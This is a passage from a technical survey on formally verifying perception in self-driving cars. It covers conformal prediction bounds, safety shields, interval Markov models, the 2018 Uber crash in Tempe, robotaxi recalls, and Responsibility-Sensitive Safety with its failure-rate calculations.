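On the mountain car, regional bounds with seven regions made the sets 21 per cent smaller than the time-based bounds did, but took five times as long to compute. With only two regions, the sets were at least 72 per cent larger. On the racing car, the regional bounds shrank the sets by only half a per cent, but they covered more of the test runs and increased the verified distance from the walls by about a centimetre. Geng and colleagues don't report results for a single constant bound, so the gain over that simpler method is unknown.

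The proof for the racing car covers five seconds of driving and takes more than 200 hours to compute. The car's controller always steers 15 degrees to one side or the other, and when the range of possible estimates allows both, the tool has to follow both futures. These multiply at every step, so Geng and colleagues merge futures that lie close together. Keeping at most 25 futures at a time cut the computation to 49 hours but reduced the verified distance from the walls to 9 centimetres.

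The seven cuts used for the racing car divide its state space into 20 boxes, but the recorded runs entered only nine of them. The method joins each empty box to a neighbour, preferably the one with the smallest bound. The 95 per cent guarantee still holds because runs so rarely enter those boxes. But the bound in those boxes doesn't measure how well the car perceives its surroundings, which matters if a new controller takes the car there.

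### Blocking actions that may be unsafe

Conformal prediction can also limit what a vehicle does while it is moving. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the taxiing task. The perception component outputs a prediction set instead of a single estimate. This is a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability. A precomputed table, called a shield, lists the actions allowed in each state. An action is allowed if the probability of failure within the next five steps is at most λ, assuming perfect perception and the best possible choices from then on. The vehicle may take an action only if the table allows it for every state in the prediction set.

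Suppose the set contains "centre, pointing straight" and "right, pointing right". All three actions (left, right and straight on) might be allowed in the first state but only a left turn in the second, so the vehicle turns left. If the set contains "far left, pointing left" and "far right, pointing right", there may be no action that is safe in both, in which case the vehicle has to stop, take another image or call for help.

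The experiments used a small wheeled robot in a simulator instead of the aircraft. Scarbro and colleagues trained and calibrated the network on 5,500 images, then used a confusion matrix of its prediction sets to compute the probabilities of failing and of getting stuck over up to 30 steps. Their shield generally made failure less likely than one that uses a single estimate. The robot also completed more runs with 95 per cent prediction sets, but fewer with 99 or 99.5 per cent sets, because larger sets more often left it with no allowed action. Part of the reduction in failures therefore came from runs that ended early.

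Scarbro and colleagues prove a guarantee for whole runs only for perfect perception. If the vehicle starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting tested, this comes to 96 per cent over 30 steps, so the formula gives almost no guarantee for runs of that length, even with perfect perception.

No theorem yet covers imperfect perception, even for single steps. The prediction sets contain the true value with the stated probability only for images that resemble the calibration images, which came from random positions on the taxiway. A shielded vehicle visits a different mix of positions. That mix depends on the shield's decisions, which depend on the calibration. Scarbro and colleagues suggest running the shielded vehicle to collect new images, recalibrating and repeating, but they leave to future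 work whether this leads to a guarantee.

### Checking an old model in a new environment

The confusion-matrix model of TaxiNet treated measured error rates as exact probabilities. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, replace each rate with a confidence interval. Their main vision example is again the mountain car, with random noise added to the images. They divide the car's range of positions and velocities into 1,008 tiles. In each tile, they record 100 position estimates and count the errors of each size. If an error of a given size occurs in 20 of the 100 estimates, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability runs from 12.7 to 29.2 per cent.

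The result is an interval Markov decision process. In this model, each probability can take any value in its interval, and a tile can have several possible successors because it covers a range of states. The model checker PRISM assumes the worst case on both counts and computes the lowest possible probability of success, 1 − β. Because the intervals come from a random sample of images, the guarantee has two layers:

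P_data[P_run(success) ≥ 1 − β] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability refers to one run of the car and the outer one to the data set. The data support at least 1 − α confidence that a run succeeds with probability at least 1 − β.

For the mountain car, success means reaching position 0.45 within 200 steps. Peper and colleagues report a success probability of at least 0.9991 for two starting states, position 0.2 with velocity 0.07 and position 0.3 with velocity 0.06. In both, the car starts near the goal, at or close to its top speed of 0.07 per step. By the standard equations for this exercise, it reaches the goal within five steps even if its engine pushes backwards all the way. Perception therefore can't affect the outcome, as in the braking cells that were safe without any braking. Peper and colleagues give no figure for a start at the bottom of the valley, where the car needs its camera.

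The outer layer also has a gap. The theorem requires every interval in the model to contain the true value, but the published algorithm widens the intervals only to allow for the several error sizes within a tile, not for the number of tiles. With α = 0.05, up to 50 of the 1,008 tiles could be expected to have a wrong interval. Widening the intervals further would fix this but lower 1 − β.

The new idea is the check on whether the model still holds somewhere else. The researchers collect runs in the new environment, with known true states, and count the errors again. For each tile they start by treating all possible error rates as equally likely, then use Bayes' rule to update this belief with the new counts. The probability that the new rates lie inside the old intervals is their confidence that the model still fits that tile. If it fits every tile with a joint confidence of 1 − γ, the old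 bound carries over:

P_belief[P_new run(success) ≥ 1 − β] ≥ 1 − γ.

Peper and colleagues tested the check mainly on a simpler artificial system, in which an agent walks towards a target it can locate only roughly. In four tests in the original environment, the confidence was between 65 and 78 per cent. The model checker guaranteed at least a 58 per cent chance of success, although the agent succeeded in every run. When the researchers shifted the estimates by 2.45 units or more, the success rate fell to about 50 per cent or lower and the confidence fell to zero. They left out smaller shifts, where a developer would most need the check, because they could not establish whether the model still held there.

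The reported confidence is also the median over all tiles, so half of them may fit worse, but the theorem requires all of them to fit at once. If two independent tiles each have a confidence of 78 per cent, the confidence that both are right is only 61 per cent, and this system has 576 tiles. The median is useful for detecting large shifts, but it can't replace 1 − γ in the guarantee.

### What distribution shift does to the guarantees

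Geng and colleagues blurred the images in their mountain-car runs, although the network had been trained on images that varied only in position and contrast. They describe this as a test under distribution shift. The bounds held because the calibration runs were also blurred. The shift was therefore between training and calibration, which conformal prediction can handle. A shift between calibration and use breaks exchangeability, and the method would not detect it.

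Lindemann and colleagues show that even a small shift of this kind can invalidate a bound. They simulated an F-16 fighter and moved the averages of two starting conditions by a fifth of a standard deviation each. An ordinary 80 per cent bound, computed from 700 runs, then covered less than 80 per cent of the new runs.

A variant called robust conformal prediction repairs this if the developer can put an upper bound on the distance between the old and new distributions. One measure of this distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For the F-16 it was about 0.129, so an 80 per cent guarantee could drop to 67 per cent. To be sure of 80 per cent in use, the developer has to aim for about 93 per cent in calibration. A 95 per cent guarantee would mean aiming for 108 per cent, so no finite error bound can provide it.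 For a camera that goes from clear air into fog, the distance would be close to 1, and no useful guarantee would be left. Estimating the distance also takes data from the new conditions.

If only the mix of situations changes, such as more night driving, and the new mix is known, the developer can give more weight to the matching calibration runs. Another variant, adaptive conformal prediction, makes no assumption about the shift and raises the bound after each error that exceeds it. But it controls only the long-run rate of such errors, so a car could meet the target even if all of them happened in one snowstorm. It also requires the true state soon after each prediction to detect these errors.

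The check by Peper and colleagues is better suited to a known change of environment, because it tests the old model against data from the new environment before the vehicle goes into service. It doesn't cover later changes.

### The controller changes the data

Lindemann and colleagues list several open problems, including finding models of perception that need little data and give end-to-end guarantees for control, and dealing with the distribution shift that arises when the controller and the error bounds depend on each other.

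An example from their survey shows when this dependence does no harm. A robot must pass within 0.6 units of two places that it can locate only with a noisy sensor. The noise is the same wherever the robot goes, so one bound C is valid for every controller, and the robot aims to pass within 0.6 − C of the sensed positions. Camera errors do depend on where the controller takes the car, as the lane-following tests in the last section showed. A small bound estimated from a car that keeps to the middle of its lane therefore cannot justify a faster controller that cuts corners. Recalibrating for the faster controller may give a larger bound, which calls for a more cautious controller, and that changes the images again.

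Later work has solved the problem for a controller that stays fixed. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) presented the first version of the regional method in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*. They assumed that the calibration runs used the same controller as the system under test, and left other cases to future work. The later version by Geng and colleagues handles more state variables but keeps this assumption. Under this assumption, they have an end-to-end guarantee, from sensor data to the vehicle's motion, as long as the equations of motion are correct and conditions stay the same. A developer who changes the controller must redo both the calibration runs and the long proof.

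Peper and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by placing the car in every tile instead of letting a controller drive it there. Their error counts can then be used for any controller, as long as errors depend only on the tile and are independent from one image to the next. But covering two state variables this way took about 100,000 images, and adding two more at a similar resolution would take about 90 million.

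All the results here come from simulators, so the gap between simulation and reality, which Lindemann and colleagues also list, remains an open problem. A developer could calibrate the error bounds on real roads by recording a vehicle's true position with more accurate instruments. But showing that failures are as rare as public traffic requires would take far more driving than the 19 trips needed for a 95 per cent guarantee.

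## The 2018 Uber crash and the gap between perception and planning

The proofs so far concern perception components that report where something is now. A car in traffic must also identify each object and predict where it will go. Errors in these tasks contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018 when a Volvo XC90 test car hit her. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

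The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records what the software computed in the last seconds before the crash.

### The last six seconds

The car had one LiDAR, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no faults. The road was dry and had working street lights. The software located each object and labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of travelling along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still.

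Herzberg was crossing from left to right, and the car was in the right-hand lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | – |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (LiDAR) | Standing still | – |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | – |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and left lane | – |
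| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | – |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | – |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm; plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

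The car was already losing a little speed before the emergency, but only because it had a right turn planned at the next junction.

### Which errors mattered

The system detected Herzberg early enough, when the car was 107 metres away, and tracked her until the impact. But whenever her label changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her tracking history. This happened 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, and again at 2.6, 1.5 and 1.2 seconds. Without a history, the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

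The lost history doesn't fully explain the wrong predictions. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds the label hadn't changed since the previous entry, so the software had some history, yet it still predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane. One reason is that these histories were only 0.3 and 0.1 seconds long. The positions in the NTSB report imply that she walked about 3 metres in the first 1.7 seconds after detection, so she moved about half a metre in 0.3 seconds and less than 20 centimetres in 0.1 seconds. The other reason is the goal that came with the label. A complete history would have contained useful information, because extending her path in a straight line from 3.9 seconds puts her in the car's lane just as the car arrives. But the software combined history with the goal, and the published data don't show which would have had more influence on the prediction.

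The NTSB gives two explanations for why the software never labelled her a pedestrian. In one passage it blames the lack of a crossing, since the design made no allowance for jaywalking. In another it says the system could identify pedestrians but failed to identify this one. The description of the design supports the second explanation. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing, but it could still predict a path from her measured speed as long as it kept labelling her a pedestrian. A steady, correct label might therefore have been enough for it to predict that she would cross the road.

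The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased by more than 5 m/s² per second. The software then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the delay ended, the software still withheld hard braking, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not if it would only reduce the severity.

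The limits on braking probably mattered more than the delay. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Braking at once within the limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 31 and 35 mph, because the deceleration could build up only slowly. Police found in tests that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Braking that hard from the same point would have almost stopped the car before it reached her.

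The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have used that capacity, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. In simulations by Volvo, the factory system braked 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, also found on a closed course that a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably.

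The only remaining safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including from 6 seconds to 1 second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, and named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber, which rarely checked its videos of operators and had removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash. People are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and they get worse as failures become rarer, so the operator was a weak substitute for the braking that Uber had suppressed.

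### What separate safety arguments would have missed

Uber had no formal safety plan at the time, so any safety arguments about this system are hypothetical. A perception argument could have claimed that the system detects objects on the road from about 100 metres away and tracks them without interruption, which was true in this crash. A claim that 99 per cent of labels are correct might also have been true, with the wrong labels for Herzberg among the remaining 1 per cent.

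A planning argument could have included the claim that the car changes its plan whenever an object's predicted path crosses its own, and that it avoids a collision if the prediction comes early enough. That claim also held. When the software placed Herzberg partly in the car's lane, it planned a path around her, and when her new predicted path blocked that route, it classified the situation as an emergency.

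Safety arguments for perception and planning could each have been made without justifying the assumptions that connect them. The planner could rely on the predicted paths only if objects kept their labels long enough to build up a history, unknown objects stood still, and anything labelled a bicycle followed its lane. All three assumptions failed for Herzberg, whose label kept changing as she crossed the road.

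In assume-guarantee terms, the missing piece is a condition on perception, together with a safe response when perception fails to meet it. One candidate is a time limit. Within τ seconds of detecting an object that could reach the car's path, the software must settle on a label, or the car must start to brake. If D is the distance at detection, S the stopping distance and v the car's speed, the car can stop in time only if

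τ ≤ (D − S)/v.

In Tempe, D was 107 metres and v was about 20 m/s. Under Uber's braking limits, the car would have travelled about 26 metres while the deceleration built up to 7 m/s², and another 16 metres before stopping, so S was 42 metres. The longest acceptable τ was therefore about 3.3 seconds. At that point the label "bicycle" was only 0.3 seconds old, too new to count as "settled" under any reasonable definition, so the car would have started to brake. At 25 mph, the top speed in Uber's later tests, τ could be up to 8 seconds.

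A steady wrong label would satisfy a time limit on labels, so the condition should also cover motion. If the software had called Herzberg a bicycle from the start, it might still have predicted that she would follow the left lane. Treating an unknown object as static amounts to reporting its speed as zero, but Herzberg was walking at about 1.8 m/s. A perception contract that limited only position errors would have allowed this error, while one that also limited velocity errors would have exposed it 5.2 seconds before impact. Alternatively, the planner could allow for every velocity compatible with the measurements, much as the preimage methods used for lane following allow for every compatible position. For a newly detected object near the road, those velocities include a walking pace into the car's path.

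Either rule would sometimes make the car brake unnecessarily, which Uber was trying to avoid. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so the company could have used recordings to estimate how often that would happen. From the same recordings, the company could also have measured how often labels kept changing for several seconds, an example of a hazardous misperception pattern (a sequence of perception errors that can lead to a crash).

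After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It also removed the braking delay and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on, which gave the car a simple safety monitor. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. But it labelled Herzberg correctly from 88 metres away, so the simulation doesn't show how the car would respond to a person whose label keeps changing.

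### Recalls since 2023

Manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Several reports from robotaxi companies describe errors at the same boundary between perception and planning, although the reports are short and the companies write them themselves.

In March 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software had detected both sections of the bus before the rear one hid the front one from view. It kept predicting that the hidden section would move forward and pull the rear section along, even though the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late. The software in Tempe discarded old observations too soon, but keeping every object's history would not have prevented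 the Cruise collision, in which the software relied on old observations for too long. The planner also needs a limit on how long a prediction may depend on something the sensors no longer detect.

A Zoox robotaxi came closer to repeating the Tempe error in May 2025. A person on an electric scooter hit the stopped car in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car then started to move, but didn't touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes the movement to software that could lose track of a person lying next to the car at speeds below 0.5 m/s. Losing track of the rider was a perception error, but it became dangerous because the car then behaved as though the rider had gone. A rule requiring the car to confirm that the space beside it is empty before setting off would have covered this case.

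In the most serious case, in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but also hit them. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software wrongly labelled this a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian forward when it should have stayed still. The car's response depended on that label, and it had no adequate safeguard in case the label was wrong.

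In these three cases, the software detected the relevant object or impact and then acted on a wrong conclusion about it. Not every recall fits this pattern. In June 2026 a Zoox car drove into the scene of a fire, and Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) explains that the software could fail to detect heavy smoke, which looks like an ordinary perception failure. Other reports are too vague to classify. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), for example, attributes a series of collisions with gates and chains to how the software detected or responded to the barriers, without separating the two.

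A recall also doesn't prove that the repair works. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for school buses but set off again while the buses still had their lights flashing or stop signs extended. The cars had evidently detected the buses, so the fault probably arose after detection. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether Waymo's update had solved the problem, and stated that most of the reported incidents had happened after the date Waymo gave for full installation.

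## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and its assumption of correct sensing

Uber's planner relied on false assumptions about other road users. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a planning model that expresses such assumptions as numbers, so that their consequences can be proved. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They aim for a car that never causes a crash, rather than one that never crashes, because a car surrounded by others can't avoid one that swerves into it.

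RSS formalizes five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another. Even the first, which is the simplest to state exactly, depends heavily on perception.

### The safe following distance

In the worst case, the lead car brakes as hard as it can while the car behind, which hasn't reacted yet, is still speeding up. Let v be the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the lead car. The car behind takes up to ρ seconds to respond, accelerates at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The lead car brakes at B at most. The smallest safe gap is

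d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the lead car.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres.

The required gap depends heavily on the parameters. If the lead car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 68.2 metres. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes values from a study of recorded driving that differ only in a shorter response time (0.3 seconds) and gentler acceleration (2 m/s²). With these values, the gap falls to 34.1 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. A higher B makes the proof cover more lead cars, but it also requires everyone to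 keep longer gaps.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The car must then give the proper response. For ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than a, and after that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped.

The proof that this car never hits the one in front is an induction over time. The car starts with a safe gap, and no collision can happen while the gap stays safe. At the moment the gap becomes too small, it equals d, which is by definition enough for the proper response to work even if the lead car brakes at B. So no collision happens before the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The argument then starts again from there and covers every later dangerous moment in the same way.

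Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. The car determines its proper response to each road user separately and obeys the strictest limit. They prove that if everyone follows the rules, no collisions occur. Hasuo describes this as assume-guarantee reasoning between vehicles, since each one guarantees responsible behaviour and may assume it of the others. Hasuo also points out two gaps. Each driving scenario needs its own rule and proof, and there are a huge number of scenarios. The existing proofs were written by hand, without a theorem prover to check them.

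### What a wrong speed does to the proof

Every quantity in the formula that changes from moment to moment comes from sensors. The car can measure its own speed well, but it has to estimate the lead car's speed and distance. If perception estimates the lead car's speed as 22 m/s when it is actually 20 m/s, the last term grows from 25 to 30.25 metres and the formula gives 37.9 metres, about 5 metres too little.

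A car that follows at 37.9 metres can do everything RSS requires and still crash. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower accelerates as much as RSS allows during its response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the stopped lead car at about 6.5 m/s. If the follower instead holds its speed during the response time, it stops 2.9 metres behind the lead car. The cautious parameters thus compensate for some sensing errors in practice, but the theorem no longer applies.

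At this speed, an error of 1 m/s in the lead car's measured speed changes the calculated safe gap by about 2.5 metres. An error in the measured distance changes the margin over that gap by the same amount. A missed car is much worse, because the planner then has no gap to check.

RSS also requires a car to brake for a pedestrian who has entered the road at a safe distance, even where cars have priority. With correct sensing, that rule would have made Uber's car brake for Elaine Herzberg. But the rule does not require braking when the software reports her as standing still in another lane.

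### Which sensing errors count

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues judge perception by its effect on driving. Let Q(s, u) be a score for how good action u is in the true state s, and let π pick the action with the highest score. Perception is accurate enough if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε.

In words, acting on the estimate ŝ is nearly always almost as good as acting on the truth. "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" illustrates how this differs from ordinary accuracy with a stopped car 150 metres ahead of a car doing 30 m/s. If the stopped car is in the same lane, the car behind has to start braking at 3 m/s² now. If it is on the roadside 5 metres away, no braking is necessary. Confusing the two positions is an error of only about 3.3 per cent of the distance, but it changes the right action. The paper therefore measures sideways position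 in lane widths.

This criterion covers comfort as well as safety. For safety, the paper singles out two errors. A safety-critical miss is a dangerous situation that the system classifies as safe, and a safety-critical ghost is a safe situation that it classifies as dangerous. Ghosts matter because braking hard at high speed for no reason can cause a rear-end collision. With the speed error above, a true gap of 40 metres produces a miss, because the car needs 43.2 metres but calculates that 37.9 is enough. At 60 metres, the same error is harmless.

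Weast (2020), of Intel, also argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that a sensing failure should count only if it stops the car from following RSS. Overlooking an object 50 metres off the road would therefore not count. This is better than scoring every error equally, but it makes the failure rate depend on the planner, as in the lane-following tests by Miao and colleagues. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues nevertheless propose to measure this rate on recordings of human drivers, and expect any reasonable planner to change the data only slightly.

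### A billion hours, or a hundred thousand

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from human drivers' rate of about one fatal accident per million hours and assume that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Their target for safety-critical sensing errors is therefore one per billion hours. Testing directly for that rate would take more than a billion hours of driving, or about 30 billion miles.

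They propose to use three subsystems instead, each built on a different technology. Each one decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the majority wins. A danger then goes unnoticed only if at least two subsystems miss it. Suppose each misses a danger with probability p per hour. If the failures are independent, any given pair fails together with probability p², and there are three pairs, so the vote fails with probability at most 3p². The same sum applies to ghosts. To allow for some dependence, they multiply by a factor c:

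P(safety-critical error) ≤ 6cp².

If c is 1, the vote meets the target as long as each subsystem fails no more than once in about 77,000 hours. About 100,000 hours of data would then be enough, instead of a billion.

Weast makes a similar calculation for two channels, one using cameras and the other radar and LiDAR. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, both fail together once in 100 million hours. This requires that either channel can make the car brake, so false alarms from both add up. Weast considers these a matter of comfort, provided that drivers behind keep their distance. Some of the paper's arithmetic exaggerates the contrast with ordinary testing. Ten million hours at 30 miles per hour is 300 million miles, not 30 billion, and the combined system would be 2,000 times safer than the human rate Weast uses, not 10,000 times.

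### How much independence is enough

Everything in these calculations rests on c. The table takes two systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours and shows what happens if some of their failures have a common cause:

| Share of failures in common | Both fail together | Value of c |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 100 million hours | 1 |
| 0.1% | Once in 9 million hours | 11 |
| 1% | Once in a million hours | About 100 |
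| 10% | Once in 100,000 hours | About 1,000 |

If just 1 per cent of failures are shared, the combined system is a hundred times less reliable than the multiplication suggests. Improving each subsystem helps little if the shared portion stays the same. With 1 per cent shared, the bound for the three-way vote becomes roughly 0.06p, and each subsystem would have to fail no more than once in 60 million hours to meet Mobileye's target.

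Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that different sensors make independent errors. Radar works in bad weather but can make errors around metal objects, while cameras handle metal objects well but perform poorly in bad weather. Fog affects both cameras and LiDAR, but cameras tend to miss objects in fog, whereas LiDAR tends to detect objects that aren't there, so the two rarely make the same mistake. They add that degraded LiDAR would make the car slow down.

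That is a good argument about the physics of sensors, but subsystems can share sources of error other than weather. RSS measures distances along and across lanes, so an error in a map will affect every subsystem that takes the lanes from it. Networks trained on similar examples may all fail to recognize the same unfamiliar object. Uber's car carried three kinds of sensor, but the software that interpreted their combined data failed.

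Failures can also coincide without any common cause, because some hours are harder than others. Suppose two systems never fail in 99 per cent of driving hours, and in the remaining 1 per cent each fails with probability 1 in 100, independently of the other. Each fails once in 10,000 hours on average. Both fail in the same hour with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is again one in a million.

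Testing each subsystem separately does not measure c. A developer has to look at failures of one system and check whether the other failed too. If none of n failures overlap, the shared portion is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes 300 failures, or 3 million hours at one failure per 10,000 hours. Showing that the systems are as good as independent means showing that it is below 0.01 per cent, which takes 300 million hours. Testing the combined system directly would take just as long, so testing the subsystems saves no test time unless engineering arguments can replace data. Developers can collect failures faster by seeking out fog, glare and odd objects, but only for the hazards they think of.

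### Rules that allow for perception error

Several extensions of RSS drop the assumption that the estimate is exact. This is easy when the error has a known limit. If the lead car's speed may be off by 2 m/s and its distance by 1 metre, the following car puts the lowest possible lead speed into the formula and adds a metre to the result. A speed reading of 20 m/s then requires a gap of 48.9 metres instead of 43.2, and the proof holds again. This is the same idea as the preimages used with perception contracts.

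*PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) named the general approach perceptual-uncertainty-aware RSS. Slides by Czarnecki list the errors it addresses as wrong labels, labels that are too general, and errors in measured quantities. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes the resulting test for a perception component. The tester compares the control actions the rules allow in the perceived scene with those they allow in a reference version of the same scene. Perception creates a risk if it leads the rules to allow an action that they forbid in the reference. For example, at a true gap of 40 metres, reading the speed of the car ahead as 22 m/s instead of 20 creates a risk because it allows the following car to carry on when it should brake. Reading it as 18 m/s does not, because the following car still brakes, as it should.

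Later work by the same group grades these errors by how much worse they make the worst permitted outcome. According to the review, the case study covers only mistakes about the type of road user, and leaves uncertainty about whether an object exists or where it is to future work.

Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, replace the fixed limit with a probability. They choose a gap that has only a small, stated probability of being too short. Suppose the speed error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. For a reading of 20 m/s, accepting a 5 per cent risk gives a gap of 47.1 metres, and accepting 0.1 per cent gives 50.3 metres. The extra distance is modest, but the calculation depends on the rarest errors following the assumed distribution, and those errors are the hardest to measure.

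Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty*, automate the repair. They use Event-B, a modelling language in which each event has a condition for when it may happen and an action that changes the state. Their tool takes a model of a controller proved safe with perfect sensing and adds a perceived state alongside the true one. The conditions for the controller's events then depend on the perceived state, while its actions change the true state. The tool also limits the controller to actions that are safe in every true state compatible with the perceived one.

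In one example, a heater must keep a pool between 30 and 40 degrees. If the sensor may be off by 3 degrees, a reading of 29 means the water is between 26 and 32. The original controller might add 11 degrees, which could take the pool to 43. The repaired one adds between 4 and 8 degrees, which is safe throughout the range. If the sensor can be off by more than 5 degrees, no action is safe for every possible temperature. Before buying a sensor, a developer can use such a model to work out how accurate it must be.

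The method has not been applied to a full driving task. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, used Event-B to prove the safety of stages of a pull-over manoeuvre, in which a simple controller takes over from an unverified one when necessary. They proved every step with a proof tool, which addresses one of Hasuo's complaints. But they assume that perception is exact and that other cars drive at constant speed, and they only suggest safety margins for handling sensing errors.

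All of these extensions still require someone to supply a limit on the error, or its distribution, and to show that it holds on the road. The heater model also assumes that each reading is fresh, so that errors don't build up. Margins don't work for missed objects. If a stationary car might be 10 metres ahead when perception reports a clear road, the only safe action is to stand still. A useful rule therefore has to assume that perception almost never misses such a car.

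### Manheim's proposal

David Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, used RSS to answer critics who doubt that proofs can be useful in the physical world. He proposed to build a guarantee for a whole car in layers:

1. A verified operating-system kernel, the core program that runs all the others. Existing proofs for such kernels rule out certain kinds of crash and deadlock, and guarantee that tasks finish on time.
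2. Failure rates for the sensors and the perception software, established with the usual engineering methods of redundancy and error detection.
3. A proof that the car, given correct sensor data, does only what RSS allows.

A neural network could still do the driving while a simple, provable program restricts its output. Manheim concludes that such a car would have "provably bounded risk".

In any hour, the chance that the car causes a crash is at most the sum of the chances of a computing fault, a sensing fault, and a failure of one of the model's other assumptions. The kernel proof reduces part of the computing term, and the RSS proof shows that the sum needs no other terms. But no theorem in the proposal quantifies the chance of a sensing fault or of a failed assumption.

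### Pedestrians, ice and the step from model to world

The sharpest critic in the comments on the post thought RSS was far too simple to count as a formalization of how to avoid accidents. The critic first objected that it leaves out pedestrians. When Manheim pointed to the part of the paper that covers them, the critic replied that the treatment is cursory and assumes pedestrians follow RSS too.

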